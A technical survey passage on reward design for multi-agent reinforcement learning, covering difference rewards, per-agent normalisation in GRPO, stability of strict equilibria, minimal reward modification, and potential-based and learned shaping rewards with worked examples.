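Immediate rewards are easier to predict than long-run returns, but computing difference rewards from them one step at a time can break the alignment between an agent's reward and the team's return in a Markov game. Suppose opening a door reduces the team's reward by 1, but the team then receives 10 per step whatever any robot does. The robot that opens the door doesn't affect the team's reward in those later steps, so its difference reward in each of them is 0. Its difference rewards for opening the door therefore total −1, and it learns to leave the door shut.

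Castellini and colleagues state that their method is equivalent to subtracting an unbiased baseline from the shared return, which would preserve alignment. This is true for a single step, but over several steps the amount subtracted depends on later states that the agent's action can change, as in the door example. COMA avoids this error in principle because its estimated returns include the later rewards, but it has to learn those returns accurately.

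The simpler calculation is safe if each robot's actions move only that robot and each robot acts only on its own observations, because robot $i$ then cannot affect the score the others would have earned without it. In other tasks, the designer has to compare long-run returns or add shaping rewards that give credit for reaching better states.

### Normalising a shared reward across unlike agents

A shared reward can also destabilise training if the learning algorithm processes it in the same way for agents with different roles. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, published in February, studied teams of language-model agents trained with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. This method runs the team on the same task several times and scores each run by

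$$A = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R$ is the run's reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation across runs. Every agent that took part in the run then learns from the same $A$.

The scaling is wrong for an agent that takes part mostly in unusual runs. Suppose four of five runs succeed with reward 1 and the other fails with reward 0, so that $\mu = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 0.4$. A success scores 0.5 and a failure scores −2. If the search agent acts once in a successful run and once in the failed one, its average squared score is about 2.1, compared with 1 across all five runs. Feng and colleagues show that this factor is

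$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation over the steps at which agent $k$ acts. The average squared size of the agent's gradient grows roughly in proportion, so an agent with unusual rewards can receive very large updates.

To address this, Dr. MAS replaces $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$, so the search agent in the example scores 1 for the success and −1 for the failure.

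The test used three agents to answer questions. One checked whether the team had enough evidence, one searched for more, and one wrote the answer. All three started from the same language model, with either shared weights or separate copies. The table gives the average accuracy over 16 attempts per question, in percent.

| Model and weights | Normalised across all agents | Normalised for each agent |
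|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, shared | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| 3 billion parameters, separate | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| 7 billion parameters, shared | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| 7 billion parameters, separate | 28.0 | 43.8 |

In the last case, the team trained with ordinary GRPO learned to stop calling the search agent. Per-agent normalisation prevented this collapse and raised the share of questions answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts from 40.5% to 58.3%. Average accuracy was 39.1% when using each agent's own mean with the overall standard deviation, and 42.9% when using the overall mean with each agent's own standard deviation, so the difference in spread caused most of the damage.

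Feng and colleagues report a relative gain of 15.2% on search, averaged over the four settings. Without the one collapsed run, the gain is about 5%. On mathematics problems, where one agent proposed solutions and another checked them, average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.5 percentage points.

Per-agent normalisation corrects the size of each agent's updates but not how credit is assigned. If a run succeeds, a search that found the crucial evidence still receives the same score as one that found nothing.

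## Making the intended behaviour the one that learning reaches

The zone game has two good equilibria under difference rewards. The rewards don't determine which robot searches which zone, but either outcome suits the team. In other games, one equilibrium is much better than another, and the designer needs the agents to reach the better one. Agents that start near the intended joint policy must move towards it, and agents that have reached it must stay there despite random variation in their rewards.

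### Strict equilibria attract learners

Take a version of Stag Hunt in which hare always pays 3, instead of the 2 used earlier.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The outcomes where both agents hunt stag and where both hunt hare are strict equilibria, because an agent that deviates alone loses 1 in the first case and 3 in the second. Here, the margin of an equilibrium means the smallest loss an agent can incur by deviating alone.

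*Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) studies which equilibria are stable and attracting when all agents use follow-the-regularized-leader. An equilibrium is stable and attracting if, for any $\delta > 0$, agents that start close enough to it stay close and converge to it with probability at least $1-\delta$. In all but degenerate games, an equilibrium has this property if and only if it is strict. The same equilibria are stable whether agents see only their own rewards or learn what every action would have earned.

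The margin explains why strict equilibria attract learning agents. If the partner hunts stag with probability $q$, hunting stag earns on average $4q - 3$ more per round than hunting hare. Near the stag equilibrium this difference is almost 1, so under multiplicative weights with $\eta = 0.1$ the odds of hunting stag double about every seven rounds. An unlucky run of rewards early on can still move the agents away from the equilibrium, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

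The proof also requires step sizes that shrink over time, but slowly enough that learning does not stall. On a typical schedule for agents that see only their own rewards, the thousandth step is about 1% as large as the first. Such agents settle well but respond weakly to later changes.

### Why learners leave a mixed equilibrium

In matching pennies, the equilibrium is for both agents to play heads and tails with equal probability. Both actions then earn the same on average, so an agent that drifts has no payoff incentive to return. In any single round, however, one action earns 1 and the other −1. Suppose both agents start at the equilibrium, use multiplicative weights with $\eta = 0.1$, and happen to play heads. Agent 1, which wants to match, moves to heads with probability 0.55, and agent 2, which wants to mismatch, moves to 0.45. Tails now earns more on average for both agents, which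 moves agent 1 back towards the equilibrium but agent 2 further away.

Giannou and colleagues prove that learning can move an agent's policy away from a mixed equilibrium. To stay very close to the equilibrium, the agent would have to receive almost equal payoffs from the actions it mixes. But with positive probability, the payoffs in a round differ by a fixed amount, and a single update then moves the policy out of that small neighbourhood.

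*No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that non-strict equilibria can't attract all nearby starting points even without randomness, when payoffs are exact and time is continuous. The proof tracks the agents' accumulated payoffs. As learning proceeds, any region of starting values for these payoffs changes shape but keeps its volume. An equilibrium in which every action has positive probability can't attract everything around it, because the surrounding region would have to shrink to nothing.

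### Sets of actions that learners stay within

Even if learners never settle, a designer may be able to confine them to a set of actions for each agent. The sets are closed under better replies if, whatever the agents play within them, any agent would earn less by switching to an action outside its own set. If matching pennies had a third action that always earned −2, heads and tails would form such a set for each agent, since they never earn less than −1. A strict equilibrium is the special case in which each agent's set contains one action.

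Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023) state in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games* that the group of policies using only these actions is stable and attracting exactly when the action sets are closed under better replies. In the extended matching pennies, agents that start near these policies would give up the third action but keep changing their mixture of heads and tails. This convergence to a set of policies is enough when the agents only need to avoid a harmful action.

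In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025) report a gap in the step of that proof that establishes convergence from a whole neighbourhood of starting policies. They prove the same equivalence for a continuous-time model in which random shocks constantly disturb the payoffs agents observe. For most standard regularisers, they also show that every agent's policy comes arbitrarily close to always choosing a single action in finite time, whatever the game and however weak the noise. The policy may then move away, but it keeps returning close to that action or another one. Learning can converge only to equilibria without randomisation, so it never converges in a game that has none, such as matching pennies.

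Under follow-the-regularized-leader, payoffs accumulate while the regularisation penalty stays the same size, so chance differences in accumulated payoff eventually outweigh the penalty and agents stop randomising. Quantal agents can go on randomising indefinitely because they respond only to current expected rewards.

### Moving the threshold in the stag hunt

Both equilibria of the stag hunt are strict, so strictness does not determine which one agents learn. If an agent expects its partner to hunt stag with probability $q$, hunting stag is the better choice only when $4q > 3$, or $q > 3/4$. The better equilibrium, where both hunt stag, has the smaller margin and is harder to reach.

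Suppose the designer gives a reward of 2 to an agent that hunts stag alone. Stag is now better when $4q + 2(1-q) > 3$, or $q > 1/2$. The reward leaves the stag equilibrium's margin at 1 and cuts the hare equilibrium's margin from 3 to 1.

Without the payment, two gradient learners that take small, equal steps both end up hunting stag only if their initial probabilities of doing so sum to more than 1.5. The payment lowers this threshold to 1. If the designer draws both probabilities uniformly at random, the payment raises the share of runs that end with both agents hunting stag from one in eight to one in two.

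The designer pays nothing when both agents hunt stag. If each agent still explores by hunting hare 2% of the time, one of them hunts stag alone in about 4% of rounds, so the designer pays about 0.08 per round on average. The payment rule stays fixed, unlike incentives that the designer adjusts during learning.

Changing the starting policies may affect the outcome more than changing the learning algorithm. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) compares four learning rules in games where one agent has private information and sends a signal to another. In games with several equilibria in which the signal reveals the information, all four rules reliably reached an equilibrium, and the starting policies determined which one. Reaching a mixed equilibrium, however, depended on whether the rule included a step that anticipates the next payoff.

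Some learning rules do select among equilibria. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) proposes one in which agents test their beliefs about one another against observed play and try new beliefs more often when they are earning little. In finite games with one state, the rule favours equilibria that maximise the lowest transformed utility among the agents. In the stag hunt, if the transformation is the same for both agents and preserves order, the rule favours stag, where the worse-off agent gets 4 instead of 3. A designer can use such a rule only if they can also choose the agents' algorithms.

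### The climbing game

Agents can miss the best outcome even when they always receive the same reward. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier showed this in 1998 with the climbing game, in which two agents' actions together select a cell in a payoff table and both agents receive the number in that cell.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
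| **Agent 1: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome, where both choose A, is a strict equilibrium with a margin of 11. But learners usually explore most at the start, and against a partner that chooses at random, A earns −6.3 on average. C earns an average of 1.7 for agent 1 and 3.7 for agent 2, so both choose C. Agent 1 then finds that B earns 6 against C, and agent 2 finds that B earns 7 against B. Their reward rises from 5 to 7 and stays there, because an agent that tried A alone would get −30.

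Exploration can also drive agents away from the best outcome after they have found it. Suppose agent 1 plays A but explores with probability $\varepsilon$, split evenly between B and C. Agent 2 then earns $11 - 26\varepsilon$ on average from A and $5.5\varepsilon$ from C, so it leaves A once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.35. Once the pair has moved to B, reducing exploration will not bring it back to A.

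Replacing the −30 penalties with 0 is not enough to fix this, because agent 1 still averages more from B (4.3) than from A (3.7) against a random partner. If the designer also raises the reward for the best outcome from 11 to 14, A averages 4.7 and is the best response for both agents from the start. If the −30 represents real damage, the designer should use the altered table only for training in simulation and judge the result by the original table.

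### Local guarantees in Markov games

Similar results hold for policy gradient in games with several states, provided that agents store a separate probability for each action in each state. Let $\Delta$ be the margin of a strict equilibrium in such a game: the smallest loss from a wrong action in any state, weighted by how often that state comes up. With rewards between 0 and 1 and exact gradients, *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that agents converge if they start within a distance of

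$$\frac{\Delta(1-\gamma)^3}{8\,n\,S\sum_i |A_i|}$$

from the equilibrium, where $S$ is the number of states. Each update reduces the distance by at least $\eta\Delta/2$, so the agents arrive after finitely many steps.

The guaranteed region is very small. Dividing the original stag hunt rewards by 4 to fit the range and treating the game as a single step ($\gamma = 0$) gives a margin of 0.25 and a radius of 0.0039. The guarantee then covers only agents that each begin by hunting stag at least 99.8% of the time, although gradient learners reach the stag equilibrium from any pair of probabilities above 75%. With 100 equally frequent states, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the same loss from a wrong action, the radius is about four billionths. The theorem shows that a strict equilibrium attracts nearby policies, but it gives a designer little help in choosing initial policies.

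Agents that must estimate gradients from their own rewards can also converge. *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which agents update their policies after each episode. If an equilibrium satisfies a second-order condition, similar to the one that identifies a maximum in calculus, the squared distance from it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ episodes, so halving the distance takes 16 times as many episodes.

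Agents can converge faster when the equilibrium is strict. They add up their gradient steps and convert the total into valid probabilities only when they need a policy. Near a strict equilibrium, the total keeps moving in the same direction until noise no longer affects the policy. With high probability, the agents then reach the exact equilibrium after a finite number of episodes and stay there.

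All these guarantees are local. They do not ensure that a strict equilibrium exists or cover agents that start farther from it, which may reach a different equilibrium or cycle forever. Even agents that start close to the target can receive a misleading run of rewards and move away permanently. Smaller steps make this less likely but slow the learning. Giannou and colleagues note that only games with a strong overall structure, such as potential games, allow guarantees beyond these.

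### Changing the rewards at the lowest cost

The payment in the stag hunt was a guess that happened to work. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) treats reward design for two agents with opposed rewards as an optimisation problem. The designer starts from a reward table $R^\circ$, chooses a target pair of policies $(p, q)$, and looks for the smallest change to $R^\circ$ that gives a table $R$ in which that pair is the only equilibrium. The designer can also set a range for the game's value $v$, which is what agent 1 gains and agent 2 loses at equilibrium.

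In a game with one state, a target can be the unique equilibrium only if the two agents mix over the same number of actions. If agent 1 mixed two actions while agent 2 always played one, agent 1's two actions would have to earn the same reward. Agent 1 could then change its mixture slightly without giving either agent a reason to deviate, so the equilibrium would not be unique. The only other condition is that the permitted range for $v$ include a number strictly between the smallest and largest rewards allowed.

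Let $R$ list agent 1's rewards, and let $I$ and $J$ be the actions that the agents use in the target. For a chosen margin $\iota > 0$, the designer solves

$$\min_{R,\,v}\ \ell(R, R^\circ) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} (Rq)_i = v & i \in I \\ (Rq)_i \le v - \iota & i \notin I \\ (p^{\top}R)_j = v & j \in J \\ (p^{\top}R)_j \ge v + \iota & j \notin J \end{cases}$$

together with the limits on $v$ and on the size of rewards. The first two lines make agent 1 indifferent among its target actions and at least $\iota$ worse off with any other. The last two do the same for agent 2, which wants $R$ to be low. The constraints are linear, so the problem is convex whenever the cost $\ell$ is. For a mixed target, a small random adjustment to the solution then rules out other equilibria with probability 1. On a laptop, Wu and colleagues solved games with 512 actions per agent in roughly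 10 seconds.

Matching pennies makes a small test case. Let the target be heads for both agents, with a margin of 0.5, and let the cost be the total change to the table. Three tables matter here, with agent 1's rewards for heads in the first row and agent 2's choice of heads in the first column:

$$R^\circ = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1.5 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

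The lowest possible cost is 2.5, and both new tables achieve it. In both, either agent would do worse by switching to tails alone. In $R_1$, agent 1's payoff would fall from 1 to −1 and agent 2's from −1 to −1.5. In $R_2$, agent 1's would fall from 0 to −1 and agent 2's from 0 to −0.5. Agents that circled under $R^\circ$ therefore have a strict equilibrium to settle on. $R_2$ is also fair, because neither agent gains from the other at equilibrium.

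The comparison changes if the designer has to cover the difference between the old and new rewards in every round, which Wu and colleagues call the forever cost. Once the agents settle, this cost is zero under $R_1$, because the reward for heads against heads has not changed, and 1 per round under $R_2$. Like the reward given to a lone stag hunter, $R_1$ changes rewards only for outcomes other than the target.

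For Markov games of fixed length, Wu and colleagues apply the same constraints in every state at every step, using returns instead of immediate rewards. At each state and step, the agents must then mix over the same number of actions as each other.

Learners may not reach an equilibrium even when it is unique. In one example, Wu and colleagues start from a five-action version of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibrium uses some actions three times as often as others. At a cost of 4, they make playing all five actions equally often the only equilibrium. The average play of no-regret learners would approach this mixture, but under follow-the-regularized-leader their policies would not settle there.

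In *The Game Changer Problem*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) restrict rewards to a fixed list of values, such as grades or whole numbers of coins. With opposed rewards, the list needs at least three values, because agent 1's reward at the target must be higher than when agent 1 deviates and lower than when agent 2 deviates. Two values are enough when rewards need not be opposed, because the designer can give each agent the higher value for its target action and the lower value for any other action, whatever the other agents do.

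Making the target action dominant means the agents no longer need to start with the right expectations. In the stag hunt with rewards limited to 0, 3 and 4, the smallest change that makes stag dominant is to give a lone stag hunter a reward of 4. Stag then earns 4 and hare earns 3, whatever the other agent does.

### The price of a large margin

A larger margin helps agents settle. In *Gradient play in stochastic games*, doubling the margin doubles the guaranteed radius and halves the bound on the number of steps from a given distance. For the method of Giannou and colleagues that adds up gradient steps, doubling the margin divides the bound on the number of episodes by 16 if the step sizes shrink as $n^{-3/4}$. But a larger margin also requires larger changes to the rewards. In the fair version of matching pennies, each extra 0.1 of margin increases the required change by 0.1, up to a margin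 of 1.

A large margin also slows adaptation if the agents accumulate payoffs. Suppose the two robots from the earlier specification use multiplicative weights with a constant step size and know what each action would have earned. While robot 2 goes left, robot 1 earns 10 by going left and would earn −10 by going right, so left's lead in total payoff grows by 20 per pass. If robot 2 switches to the right, going right earns 10 and going left earns 0, so the lead shrinks by only 10 per pass. After 1,000 passes on the left, robot 1 needs another 2,000 before it is as likely to go right as left.

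The specification allows a loss of 1,000 over the first 200 passes after such a switch, but robot 1 would lose almost 2,000. A larger step size doesn't shorten the delay, because it magnifies the old evidence as much as the new, and a step size that shrinks over time lengthens it. If the designer had scored that collision at 0 instead of −10, the lead would have grown half as fast and the delay would be 1,000 passes.

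A gradient learner that corrects its probabilities after every update has no such lead to undo. With a step size of 0.001, robot 1 would shift 0.005 of its probability from left to right on each pass and complete the change in 200 passes, regardless of how long it had been going left. It would lose about 1,000, so a slightly larger step would meet the specification. The method that reaches a strict equilibrium exactly in finite time does so because its total keeps growing after the policy stops changing, and it has to reverse that excess before the policy can move again.

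Raising the margin by making an action dominant carries a different risk, that the agent will keep choosing the action after it has stopped being useful. Suppose a stag hunter's partner breaks down and never hunts stag again. If the designer pays 4 for hunting stag alone, the agent keeps hunting stag and collects the payment every round but catches nothing. If the payment is 2, hare is the better choice once the partner hunts stag less than half the time, so an agent that learns of the breakdown goes back to hare and earns 3.

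## Adding shaping rewards without changing the equilibria

Rewarding an agent for hunting stag alone made cooperation easier to reach, but it also moved the game's mixed equilibrium. A designer who is content with the existing equilibria may only want agents to find one sooner, especially when rewards are rare. The designer can then add a shaping reward to guide the agents during training and still judge the result by the original rewards.

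A carelessly designed shaping reward can lead an agent to pursue that reward instead of the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal received extra reward for making progress. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect the extra reward repeatedly.

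### The potential-based form

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell gave a form of shaping reward that rules out such loops for a single agent:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\Phi$ is a shaping potential, the designer's rating of how promising each state is. It depends only on the state, unlike the game potential, which earlier sections also wrote as $\Phi$. At each step, the shaping reward adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves.

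Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and an agent moves from a start state through a middle state to an end state. The middle state has a potential of 5, and the other two have a potential of 0. The agent receives a shaping reward of $0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$ for the first step and $0.9 \times 0 - 5 = -5$ for the second. The second reward comes one step later, so the discounted sum is $4.5 + 0.9 \times (-5) = 0$.

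The same cancellation happens on every path. The potential of each state along the way appears once with a plus sign on arrival and once with a minus sign on departure, with the same discount both times. Over $T$ steps, only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If play continues forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the designer has to give every terminal state a potential of zero. Otherwise the agent keeps a bonus for ending in one terminal state instead of another. The discount factor in $F$ must also match the one the agent uses to learn.

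### Why the equilibria stay the same

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to Markov games. Give each agent $i$ its own potential $\Phi_i$. By the sum above, its shaped return under any joint policy $\pi$ is

$$\tilde V_i^{\pi}(s) = V_i^{\pi}(s) - \Phi_i(s).$$

The subtracted term depends on the starting state but not on anyone's policy. If agent $i$ switches policy while the others keep theirs, it gains or loses exactly as much as it would have without shaping. Shaping therefore leaves its best responses and the Nash equilibria unchanged. The argument holds whether the designer shapes one agent's rewards or everyone's.

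Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove this by a different route and add a converse. If a shaping function does not have the potential-based form, it changes the equilibrium policies for some transition probabilities and rewards. Only the potential-based form is therefore safe without knowledge of the game, though other bonuses can be harmless in particular games. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 2 for entering the middle state and does not subtract it when the agent leaves. If one agent can go straight to the end for a reward of 1, or through the middle for a reward of 0, the bonus reverses its choice. If the reward for going straight is 3, the same bonus does not change the agent's choice.

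Because the shaped return differs from the original only by a constant, shaping also preserves the margin of a strict equilibrium, the game potential of a Markov potential game, and exact policy gradients. Potential-based shaping therefore cannot enlarge the regions of attraction that theorems about exact gradient learning guarantee. In a one-step game such as the stag hunt, it adds the same constant to every outcome and has no effect. Shaping can help only agents that have to estimate returns from experience.

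### Shaping can change which equilibrium is reached

Devlin and Kudenko prove that a Q-learner with a fixed shaping potential $\Phi$ behaves exactly like an unshaped Q-learner whose initial estimate $Q(s,a)$ is higher by $\Phi(s)$ for every action. Giving a state a potential of 5 is thus equivalent to having the agent start out believing that the state is worth 5 more. The equivalence requires the agent to choose actions by comparing the actions' estimated values, as greedy agents and most exploring agents do.

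An agent's beliefs affect which states it explores. A single Q-learner that explores enough still finds the best policy eventually. When several agents learn together, one agent's exploration changes what the others experience, so the group can settle on a different equilibrium.

Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game by Craig Boutilier. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, where the reward is 9, and a branch where both agents must coordinate. On the second branch, the reward is 10 if their actions match and -10 if they differ. Coordinating and playing safe are both equilibria, but differing is not, because the first agent could switch to the safe branch.

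Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate in 72% of 100 runs. A potential that rose along the path to coordination increased this to 100%. When the designer instead gave the highest potential to the state the agents reach by acting differently from each other, they never learned to coordinate and always played safe. Playing safe is still an equilibrium of the original game, but a worse one than coordinating. Bonuses that were not potential-based, fixed at 5, 10 and 30 for entering states on the way to acting differently, made the agents learn to act differently.

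In this test, the agents with the misleading potential settled after about 10,000 episodes and unshaped agents after about 29,000, but the unshaped agents reached a better average outcome.

Lu and colleagues suggest choosing a potential close to $V_i^*(s)$, the agent's return at an equilibrium. If the match is exact, all future shaped returns at that equilibrium are zero, so the agent can find its best action from the immediate shaped reward. But computing $V_i^*$ requires solving the game first, and if the game has several equilibria, the designer also has to choose which one to use.

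### Potentials that change during learning

A designer may want to revise the potential as training reveals which states are useful. Suppose the middle state's potential rises from 5 to 8 while the agent is there. If the shaping reward for leaving subtracts the new value, the agent's shaping rewards are 4.5 and −8, and their discounted sum is $4.5 - 7.2 = -2.7$. The guarantee then no longer holds, because an agent that can skip the middle state would give up as much as 2.7 of real return to avoid this loss.

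Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, restore it by fixing the value at the moment of arrival:

$$F(s, t, s', t') = \gamma\Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t),$$

where $t$ is the time at which the agent arrived in $s$ and $t'$ is the time at which it arrives in $s'$. In the example, the agent pays back 5 on leaving, although the potential is now 8, and the sum is again 0. The terms cancel on every path as before, so the equilibria stay the same even if the potential never stops changing.

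To test this, Devlin and Kudenko drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time an agent entered a state. In a version of the coordination game where the safe branch gave a reward of 5, the shaped agents settled only on equilibria of the original game. They also coordinated more often than unshaped agents, which coordinated less than 10% of the time. The guarantee covers the agents' goals but not their learning speed. In a maze with one agent, the same kind of random shaping delayed learning, but the agent still found the shortest route.

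A changing potential is no longer equivalent to a set of initial beliefs, because the initial estimates cannot include revisions that come later.

### Combining potentials with difference rewards

In the 2014 paper *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues combined shaping with difference rewards, which subtract the score the team would have had without the agent. Their first method keeps the team score $G$ as the reward and uses the score without the agent as the potential:

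$$G(s, a, s') + \gamma G(s'_{-i}) - G(s_{-i}).$$

The first method needs no hand-written potential and preserves the equilibria of the common reward. The second method adds a hand-written potential to the difference reward and preserves that reward's equilibria, which can differ from those of the common reward in games with several states.

The second method gave the largest gains. In one test, 100 agents chose among five beach sections, and a section with $x$ visitors added $xe^{-x/7}$ to the team score. An even spread scores about 5.7, while sending seven agents to each of four sections and the other 72 to the fifth scores about 10.3. With the added potential, agents converged 23.8 times faster than with difference rewards alone. However, the designer had nearly given them the answer, because the potential rewarded each agent for going to its assigned section in the high-scoring arrangement.

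In the other test, four agents looked for points of interest on a 100-by-100 grid. The potential contained much less information here and only encouraged the agents to move away from the centre, yet adding it raised the team score by 196% over difference rewards alone. Difference rewards were a weak baseline in this test, since even purely individual rewards did better.

### Outdated rewards in stored experience

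Many deep learning methods keep a replay buffer of past steps and learn from random samples of it. A stored shaping reward reflects the potential at the time the agent took that step. If the potential later changes, the designer has to decide what to do with the stored rewards. The table shows the options in the earlier example, where the middle state's potential rises from 5 to 8.

| Potentials used | Step into the middle | Step out | Discounted sum |
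|---|---|---|---|
| The value held on arrival, for both steps | 4.5 | −5 | 0 |
| New value only for the step out | 4.5 | −8 | −2.7 |
| New value only for the step in | 7.2 | −5 | 2.7 |
| New value for both steps | 7.2 | −8 | 0 |

Bahrpeyma's analysis, published in August 2026, separates three properties that a designer might want: the shaping rewards cancel along a path, the stored reward is the one the agent received, and the values the agent is trying to learn do not keep changing. Keeping the values held on arrival gives the first two but not the third. A random sample mixes steps from many episodes, so an agent may combine a step into the middle from an early episode, stored as 4.5, with a step out from a later one, stored as −8. Each reward was correct in its own episode, but together they again give −2.7.

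Recomputing both terms with the current potential makes the sampled rewards consistent with one another, but it discards the original rewards, and the targets move again at the next revision. A designer can also revise the potential only at set intervals and empty the buffer each time, which wastes experience. Limiting how fast the potential changes reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which compromise works best. Methods that learn only from fresh experience avoid outdated rewards, but their targets still move when the potential changes.

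### When a language model rewrites the weights

A July 2026 experiment tested potentials that change very often. Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model with 3 billion parameters to turn an operator's instruction, such as "avoid collisions", into five weights between 0 and 5. The shaping potential was the weighted sum of five features of the state, such as how close the agents were to their targets:

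$$\Phi(s; w) = \sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j\,\phi_j(s).$$

The agents learned with QMIX, a method that combines the agents' individual value estimates into a team value through a neural network. Its replay buffer held 5,000 episodes. The experiment compared four conditions:

- **No shaping.**
- **Rewriting.** The language model produced new weights for every episode.
- **Freezing by phase.** The model set the weights at the start of each phase of training, and they stayed fixed until the next.
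- **Smoothing.** The weights moved a fifth of the way towards the model's latest answer in each episode, so that $w_t = 0.2\,w_{\text{model}} + 0.8\,w_{t-1}$.

Each of the three tasks had three agents. In Simple Spread, the agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. In Level-Based Foraging, several agents had to load the same food at the same time. In the StarCraft task, three marines fought three others. Each result is the average percentage of successes or wins over five training runs of 100,000 episodes.

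| Task | No shaping | Rewriting | Freezing | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | 74.4 | 15.2 | 84.1 | 86.7 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.1 | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.9 |
| StarCraft, three against three | 98.8 | 96.4 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

Rewriting ruined performance in Simple Spread, where unshaped agents already did fairly well. In the foraging task, unshaped agents almost never succeeded, and every form of shaping solved the problem. Keddouri and colleagues propose that the danger depends on how well agents do without shaping. But there is only one task at each level of unshaped performance, so other differences between the tasks could equally explain the pattern.

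The cause of the collapse is also uncertain. Keddouri and colleagues blame outdated rewards in the buffer, moving targets and shaping rewards that failed to cancel. But the weights changed only between episodes, so the rewards still cancelled within each episode if the terminal potential was zero. Outdated rewards cannot be the whole explanation either. In a smaller test on Simple Spread, the team replaced QMIX with VDN, which adds the agents' values together, and kept the rest of the setup. Rewriting then reduced success only from 80.0% to 75.2%.

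Smoothing probably did little about outdated rewards, because about two-thirds of any revision takes effect within five episodes, while the buffer covers 5,000. It does reduce random variation in the language model's answers to the same instruction. Its benefit was also erratic. In single runs on Simple Spread, final success was 42% when the weights moved a tenth of the way to their revised values in each episode, 86% at a fifth and 57.5% at three-tenths.

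Freezing leaves old rewards in the buffer for up to 5,000 episodes after each change of phase. Because the potential is a weighted sum, a designer could instead store the five features with each state and recompute both terms whenever the agent samples a step. The experiment did not test this option.

### Shaping rewards that agents learn

A neural network can also learn the shaping reward from the agents' own experience. Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, published in May, replace a rare environmental reward with a learned reward for each observation and action. The network compares pairs of 16-step segments of play and learns to give a higher total to the segment that earned more from the environment. If $\hat R(\tau)$ is the learned total for segment $\tau$, the network's probability of preferring $\tau$ to $\tau'$ is

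$$\frac{e^{\hat R(\tau)}}{e^{\hat R(\tau)} + e^{\hat R(\tau')}}.$$

Totals of 1 and 0, for example, give a probability of 73%. Training alternates between improving this reward and improving the agents' policies.

Abboud and Gal prove that the learned rewards preserve the Nash equilibria if they rank all possible courses of play exactly as the original rewards do and the environment has no randomness. The proof also requires that the other agents do not randomise. In the stag hunt, raising the reward for hunting stag together from 4 to 10 keeps the order of the outcomes, but against a partner that hunts stag half the time, it raises the average reward for hunting stag from 2 to 5, above the 3 for hunting hare. The guarantee therefore covers only equilibria in which nobody randomises. A network that learns from short segments and local observations will not match the ranking exactly, which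 weakens even this guarantee.

The experiments with ARMS used teams of 8, 16 and 32 agents that had to reach a series of goals on a crowded grid. The environment gave out accumulated rewards only every 20 steps. Agents that learned independently earned more with ARMS than with no shaping or with a potential based on distance to the goal. With MAPPO, a method that trains all agents with one shared value estimate, the gains were clearest for 16 and 32 agents. When rewards came immediately, ARMS had no advantage.

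Some agents learned to step back and forth, collecting a small reward on every other step. The original reward allowed this, and a learned reward that ranks play in the same way also allows it. The network was then trained on little else and had no examples from which to learn that other behaviour was better. More exploration reduced the problem.

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (November 2025), Akella had reached a much more negative conclusion. Each of three agents in Simple Spread learned its own shaping reward from local information. They averaged −24.20, compared with −23.19 for independent agents without learned shaping and 1.92 for MAPPO. Akella calls the 1.01-point difference between the first two an improvement, but the agents with learned shaping scored lower, and the difference was not statistically significant.

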